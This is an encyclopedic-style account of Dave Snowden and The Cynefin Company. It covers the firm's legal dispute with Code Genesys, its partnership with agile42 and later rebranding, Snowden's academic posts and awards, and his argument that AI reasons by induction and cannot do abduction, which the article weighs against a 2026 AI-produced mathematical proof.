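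The merger had failed by the end of the year. Cognitive Edge told its network that it could not give details for legal reasons but was seeking an amicable solution. It added that Code Genesys had no licence to use its intellectual property and no right to use its trademarks. Code Genesys sued Cognitive Edge in a US federal court under a 2018 case number. The companies settled on 7 October 2019, and Code Genesys dropped the suit.

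Three days later, on 10 October, customers told Cognitive Edge that they had received an email linking to the website of Spryng.io, a business connected with Code Genesys. *Memorandum & Order* (2019), by Talwani, the federal judge in the case, summarises Snowden's sworn statement about the site. According to Snowden, the site made claims about who owned the Spryng.io platform and its underlying technology, criticised Cognitive Edge's patents, and suggested that the court had considered the merits of the original dispute and agreed with Code Genesys. In fact, the settlement had ended that case.

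Cognitive Edge asked for corrections. Code Genesys made some changes, but Cognitive Edge still considered the pages false and disparaging. It sued on 14 October for breach of the settlement and later added a claim of false advertising. The judge issued a temporary order on 15 October and a preliminary injunction on 7 November. The injunction required Code Genesys to remove certain material and keep to the settlement.

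Code Genesys had opposed the injunction only by arguing that the case did not belong in federal court. It said that state courts normally enforce settlements, and that no more than $75,000 was at stake, which was too little for a federal case based on the parties being from different places. Judge Indira Talwani agreed that a settlement alone did not give her jurisdiction, but ruled that the false advertising claim did, because it rested on federal law. Since Code Genesys had not disputed the facts, she accepted Cognitive Edge's version for the purpose of the injunction.

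After a trial without a jury, the court awarded $134,000 in January 2021. Salvatore (2021), in *Tech Co. Wins $134K After Trial With Former Merger Partner*, reported that the judge found the former partner had broken the settlement and misled potential customers by suggesting it had won the earlier lawsuit. Law360's case page, *Cognitive Edge Pte Ltd. v. Code Genesys, LLC et al* (2019), links that report to Cognitive Edge's suit.

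Cognitive Edge won the dispute over what Code Genesys said after the settlement. The original dispute ended without a ruling, so the award does not establish why the merger failed or which company was to blame. In these records, Code Genesys's view of the merger appears mainly in Cognitive Edge's description of the website, which is a poor basis for judging that view.

### The agile42 partnership and the new name

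Cognitive Edge announced new investors late in 2018. Marion Eickmann and Andrea Tomasini, founders of the coaching and training company agile42, would form a venture with Snowden as equal partners, provisionally called "New Cognitive Edge". He had known them for seven years and had worked with them on software and strategy. On The Cynefin Company's blog, he said their relationship rested on trust rather than legal documents, and contrasted it with cultures that try to define and codify everything before they act. He did not name Code Genesys in that passage, but readers could easily have made the connection.

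Eickmann was to be chief executive. Snowden would run research and development and continue building the Cynefin Centre, which became a unit of the new company. Tomasini would share responsibility for software with Snowden and the Singapore team. Bealing left, and Snowden wrote that there would have been no company without Bealing's early drive.

Other appointments addressed weaknesses that the firm acknowledged. It said it had underused its network of practitioners, so it created a unit for them under Sonja Blignaut, who had belonged to the network since the IBM years. Martin von Weissenberg, a former agile42 coach, took over training. The firm also promised to update SenseMaker to make it more stable and meet new European security requirements. The partners hoped to complete the agreements by the end of 2018 and hold their first strategy meeting in February 2019.

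It is unclear how long the equal partnership lasted, or who now runs the business from day to day. The firm's "About" page mentions neither agile42 nor a chief executive.

Cognitive Edge later became The Cynefin Company. The company's undated announcement places the beginnings of the Cynefin framework twenty-two years earlier. If that means the first models of 1999, the change came in 2021. The firm had worked on the change for more than 18 months and wanted to bring Cognitive Edge, SenseMaker and the Cynefin Centre together under one brand. It may also have chosen the name because many more managers had heard of Cynefin than of Cognitive Edge. The two Cognitive Edge companies keep their legal names but trade under the new one.

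### What the firm sells in 2026

The firm now describes itself as a research and strategy business. It sells SenseMaker licences, training and a premium membership with course discounts. One package combines a licence with training in how to use the software. Courses advertised in December 2026 include a three-module introduction to the framework, a session on estuarine mapping in February 2027 and a longer "Basecamp" in April.

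The company also sells physical products, including Hexi, a set of hexagonal cards based on the European Commission's crisis guide. In November 2022 Snowden wrote on The Cynefin Company's blog that the first packs had sold out much faster than expected. He had found in workshops that the cards held people's attention and let them see and move ideas instead of having to remember them.

The firm introduced the Cynefin Field Guide Series in October 2026, which it counted as the framework's 27th anniversary. The series is separate from the Commission's guide and combines ideas, methods and practical advice in a format people can carry around and write in. In December the firm was still inviting readers to join a launch list.

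Besides being chief scientific officer, Snowden directs the Cynefin Centre, according to KMWorld's *Dave Snowden*. ISPOR, a health economics society, gives the centre's full name as the Cynefin Centre for Applied Complexity in its biography *Dave Snowden, PhD*.

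## Academic posts, awards and public views, including on AI

Alongside his work for the firm, Snowden has held posts at universities in Britain, Italy, South Africa, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore. His biographies do not list a regular chair, meaning a salaried professorship on the permanent staff. A visiting or adjunct professor usually has a main job elsewhere and lectures or does research at the university part-time, often unpaid. An honorary fellowship is a similar but looser connection. South African universities use "extraordinary professor" for outside experts appointed part-time, so the title does not rank above an ordinary professorship.

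### University posts

Event organisers tend to reuse old biographies, so it is hard to tell which posts Snowden still holds. The biography used by DevOpsDays, a series of software conferences, lists him as a visiting professor at Bangor. The University of Hull's announcement of his talk, *Annual Mike Jackson Lecture* (2023), is a better guide because it comes from a university. It lists him as a visiting professor at Hull and puts Bangor and several other posts in the past. *Strategy in the context of uncertainty* (Snowden, 2005) lists the posts he held in December 2005. A later biography from Gapingvoid, a consultancy that works with him, adds Surrey.

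| University | Title | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | Visiting professor | Current in March 2023 |
| Bangor | Visiting professor | Past by March 2023 |
| Pretoria and Stellenbosch | Extraordinary professor | Past by March 2023 |
| Hong Kong Polytechnic | Adjunct professor | Current in December 2005, past by March 2023 |
| Warwick | Honorary fellow in knowledge management | Current in December 2005, past by March 2023 |
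| Canberra | Adjunct professor of knowledge management | Current in December 2005, since ended |
| Cattolica, Italy | MiNE fellow | Current in December 2005 |
| Surrey | Exact title unclear | Past, no dates |
| Nanyang, Singapore | Senior fellow, during a sabbatical | Past, no dates |

An undated biography from the Ukrainian business school LvBS instead lists the Pretoria and Stellenbosch posts as current. Hull is the post he is most likely to hold now. ISPOR also lists it as current in a biography written in 2023 or later, but that does not establish that he still holds it in late 2026.

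The biography with Snowden's 2017 TEDx talk places the Centre for Applied Complexity at Bangor University, and Gapingvoid describes programmes there on social inclusion, health and citizens' involvement in government. Today he directs the Cynefin Centre for Applied Complexity, which is part of his own firm but could easily be mistaken for a university department.

### Awards, editing and research councils

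According to his biographies, the Academy of Management, an association of management scholars, gave Snowden a special award for originality in knowledge management and later named his 2007 article with Boone the year's best practitioner paper. The second award was for writing aimed at managers, so it is weak evidence of how well researchers had tested the framework.

The University of Hull gave Snowden an award in 2023 for his "Outstanding Contribution to Systems Thinking", according to ISPOR. It also chose him to give that year's annual lecture in honour of Mike Jackson, formerly of Hull, who had criticised the European Commission's crisis guide in 2021. The guide was one of the lecture's announced subjects.

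In 2025 Snowden received the KMWorld Community Award. In its tribute, the magazine praised him for resisting "easy or fashionable solutions" but described him as beginning his career at IBM, which leaves out more than a decade at Datasolve and Data Sciences. Earlier, IBM's marketing department had chosen him as one of six "on-demand thinkers" for a worldwide advertising campaign.

Snowden has been an editor-in-chief of the journal *Emergence: Complexity and Organization* (E:CO). The University of Hull described the role as current in 2023, while ISPOR describes it as a past role. His biographies also say that in 2006 he directed a research programme on emergence for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. In emergence, a system shows patterns that none of its parts has alone. In 2007 he joined a panel reviewing complexity research for the US National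 Science Foundation. Such panels advise on which proposals to fund, so both funders presumably considered him competent to judge other people's research. The biographies do not say how long either role lasted or what it produced.

### Naturalising sense-making and anthro-complexity

Snowden calls his approach naturalising sense-making. Philosophers "naturalise" a subject by basing it on the findings of natural science, and he wants to do this for the study of how people understand situations. He was using the label by March 2007, when he announced a talk at Hull in his blog post *seminar in hull*.

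Snowden distrusts case studies as a basis for management advice. Management researchers often look at successful companies, find what they have in common and recommend it to everyone else. In Amplifying Cognition's podcast interview *Dave Snowden on abductive reasoning, estuarine mapping, AI and human capability* (2023), he objected that these researchers use too few cases, mistake coincidence for cause, and produce recipes for a world that has since changed. His firm instead studies the natural science relevant to a problem for five or six years, then experiments for three or four more before building a method.

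Estuarine mapping, the firm's method for deciding what to change, grew out of a lecture on constructor theory that Snowden heard at a philosophy festival in Hay-on-Wye. Constructor theory is an approach to physics, associated with David Deutsch, that describes the world in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. Snowden adapted this for the step in which a group marks off what it cannot change. He got a good question to ask managers from the physics, but the physics is not evidence that the method works. Unlike a law of nature, which applies to everybody, a limit such as a fixed budget may hold only until someone senior agrees to change it.

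He has drawn another lesson from a 2013 experiment on radiologists, which he described in the podcast and again in *RSGT2026 Dave Snowden Keynote* (2026). Drew, Vo and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last case. They found that 83% of the radiologists did not see the gorilla, and most of those had looked straight at it. Snowden concludes that an organisation should present a situation to its whole workforce at once, then talk to the few who interpret it differently.

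The experiment supports the idea that experts miss what they are not looking for. But the researchers knew the gorilla was there, whereas a manager who finds that 17% of staff disagree with the rest cannot tell from the number whether those staff have noticed something or are mistaken. Snowden's reliance on a psychology experiment with 24 participants is also somewhat at odds with the same interview, in which he cited psychology's trouble in repeating its results as a reason to distrust social science.

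Anthro-complexity is Snowden's name for the study of complexity in human systems. The Cynefin Company holds that people and societies are "radically different" from insects, birds, robots and chemical reactions, so researchers cannot model them in the same way. This extends Snowden's 2002 objection to comparisons with ant colonies and flocks. He is enthusiastic about natural science, but the firm uses it only to set the outer bounds of what a method can assume, within which people's intentions and judgement still matter.

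ISPOR's biography says that naturalising sense-making "has been acknowledged as one of five distinct schools" in its field. It does not name the other four or say who made the list. It also cites a Durham University review that counted him among the leaders in applying complexity science to organisations, but does not give the review's title or date.

Outside the firm, the clearest supporter of Snowden's wider programme is David Gurteen, who runs a long-standing knowledge management network. In Conversational Leadership's *cynefin events*, Gurteen wrote that nobody had influenced his thinking more than Snowden. He defines anthro-complexity as the study of complex systems and processes in human societies. That definition would include the work of many economists and sociologists unfamiliar with Snowden, and it omits the claim that human complexity differs in kind from other complexity.

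Academics have adopted the Cynefin framework more readily than the theory behind it. The statistician Simon French, for example, used its domains in *Cynefin, Statistics and Decision Analysis* (2012) without having to accept anything about naturalising or anthro-complexity. French worked at Warwick, where Snowden had been an honorary fellow in a different subject.

### Abductive reasoning and AI

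Snowden was wary of algorithms well before chatbots became popular. The description of his 2017 TEDx talk, *Complexity, citizen engagement in a post-social media time*, begins, "Anything an algorithm can interpret an algorithm can create". The talk proposed networks of people as an alternative. In Cognitive Edge's *Swarm ‘intelligence’ 2 of 2* (2019), he ranked AI with nuclear war, biological engineering and global warming as an existential threat. He worried about politicians using it to sort people into groups that reinforced their prejudices, and about unchecked automated decisions.

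His later argument is mainly about reasoning. He says that language models work by induction, generalising from many past cases, but that people facing complex situations need abduction because the past is a poor guide there. He concludes that people who rely on models will lose the kind of judgement they most need.

In a post on The Cynefin Company's blog, Snowden used an example about beans from the writer Erik Larson to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Someone who knows that every bean in a bag is white can deduce that a bean from the bag will be white. Someone who has seen only white beans come out may infer by induction that the rest are white too. Abduction is a guess at an explanation. Someone who knows that the beans in the bag are white and finds some white beans may guess that they came from the bag. The guess may be wrong, but it gives the person something to check.

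The American philosopher Charles Peirce, who developed the idea of abduction, held that if a surprising fact would be unremarkable were some hypothesis true, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Snowden defines abduction more loosely, as finding the shortest connection between apparently unconnected things, and includes metaphor, music and art among the ways people do it. He concedes that the same habit makes people prone to conspiracy theories.

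In the blog post he called AI "inductive almost by definition" and said abduction appears to be unique to humans, since people can have insights without a training dataset. He added that Larson thinks machines may never be capable of abduction. In his January 2026 keynote he drew the same contrast: "Abduction is how humans reason; computers are inductive".

Snowden relies mostly on everyday comparisons to argue that people lose judgement by using AI. He told Amplifying Cognition that he can smell snow coming but his children cannot. In 2019 he wrote that computers might match human intelligence partly because people were "planning to meet them half way", by letting procedures and devices replace their judgement. He called this a rhetorical device but stood by it. *Balancing AI Power with Human Judgment*, a short video whose unnamed speaker is very probably Snowden, compares language models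 to satellite navigation. The speaker carries two GPS units when walking, but about once a month he uses a map and compass to keep up the skill. None of this measures how much judgement people lose by using AI, or how quickly, but the worry is reasonable because most skills fade without practice.

Snowden does not want people to give up AI. In 2019 he accepted its use in navigation and medical diagnosis. He told Amplifying Cognition that models trained on carefully chosen historical examples could alert people to weak signals, such as a pattern resembling the early stages of past terrorist plots. People would then decide what the pattern meant. The speaker in the video had used a language model that morning to summarise one of his own presentations for a client, and was pleased with the result. But he won't use one for a first search, because he might miss something unexpected. He gives the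 example of finding, in a library card index, what he remembers as an essay on art by the young Stalin. Mannaz promised "value from AI without depending on it" in *Beyond the algorithm*, the programme for a September 2026 event that Snowden co-led in London.

The first premise has become much harder to defend. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems, on the usual assumptions, no fast algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique does. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the proof in messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area often use a code, which writes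 down a solution with enough redundancy that a few spot checks will expose errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" rather than either of the two she might have expected.

An AI trained on past mathematics therefore produced a central idea that a leading specialist did not recognise from earlier work. Snowden could answer that the system was still generalising, only on a huge scale. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* makes a similar argument, that a model can imitate abduction by making hundreds of guesses and keeping those that pass a test. But Snowden uses the word broadly enough to make the distinction between imitation and real abduction hard to maintain. In The Cynefin Company's *A brief conversation with Gary Klein*, an exchange with a psychologist who studies decision-making, he classed "shaking the tree" to see what happens as an abductive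 technique, and trying a thousand strange constructions to see which survive looks much the same.

A better reply is that answers can be checked in mathematics but not in complex social situations. OpenAI's proof came with a version that the proof checker Lean could verify, so a machine could easily reject bad ideas. Nobody can try a thousand reorganisations of the same hospital and keep the one that works. Squishy Computer uses the point about mathematics to explain why AI is automating fields with verifiable answers first. Snowden does not make this reply in his 2019 post, the 2023 interview or the 2026 keynote slides. His firm came closest in *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable*, an unsigned newsletter from March 2026. It gave machines the leading role in the clear domain and a supporting one in the complicated domain. In the complex domain, they could help detect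 patterns after people had run experiments. The reason it gave was that machines "cannot create meaning", not that answers in the complex domain are hard to check.

The reply defends only part of Snowden's argument. If social situations offer no quick test, human hunches cannot be tested quickly either. Snowden acknowledged this in the podcast when he described three people with three different intuitions and asked which was right. The lack of a quick test is a good reason for people to choose the experiments and answer for the results, but it does not show that only people can think of the ideas.

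Snowden's worry about lost skills still holds after the Unique Games proof, because it never depended on AI being bad at abduction. People are more likely to stop practising a skill when a machine does it well. Moshkovitz's messages lend some support to this worry, because she found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help.
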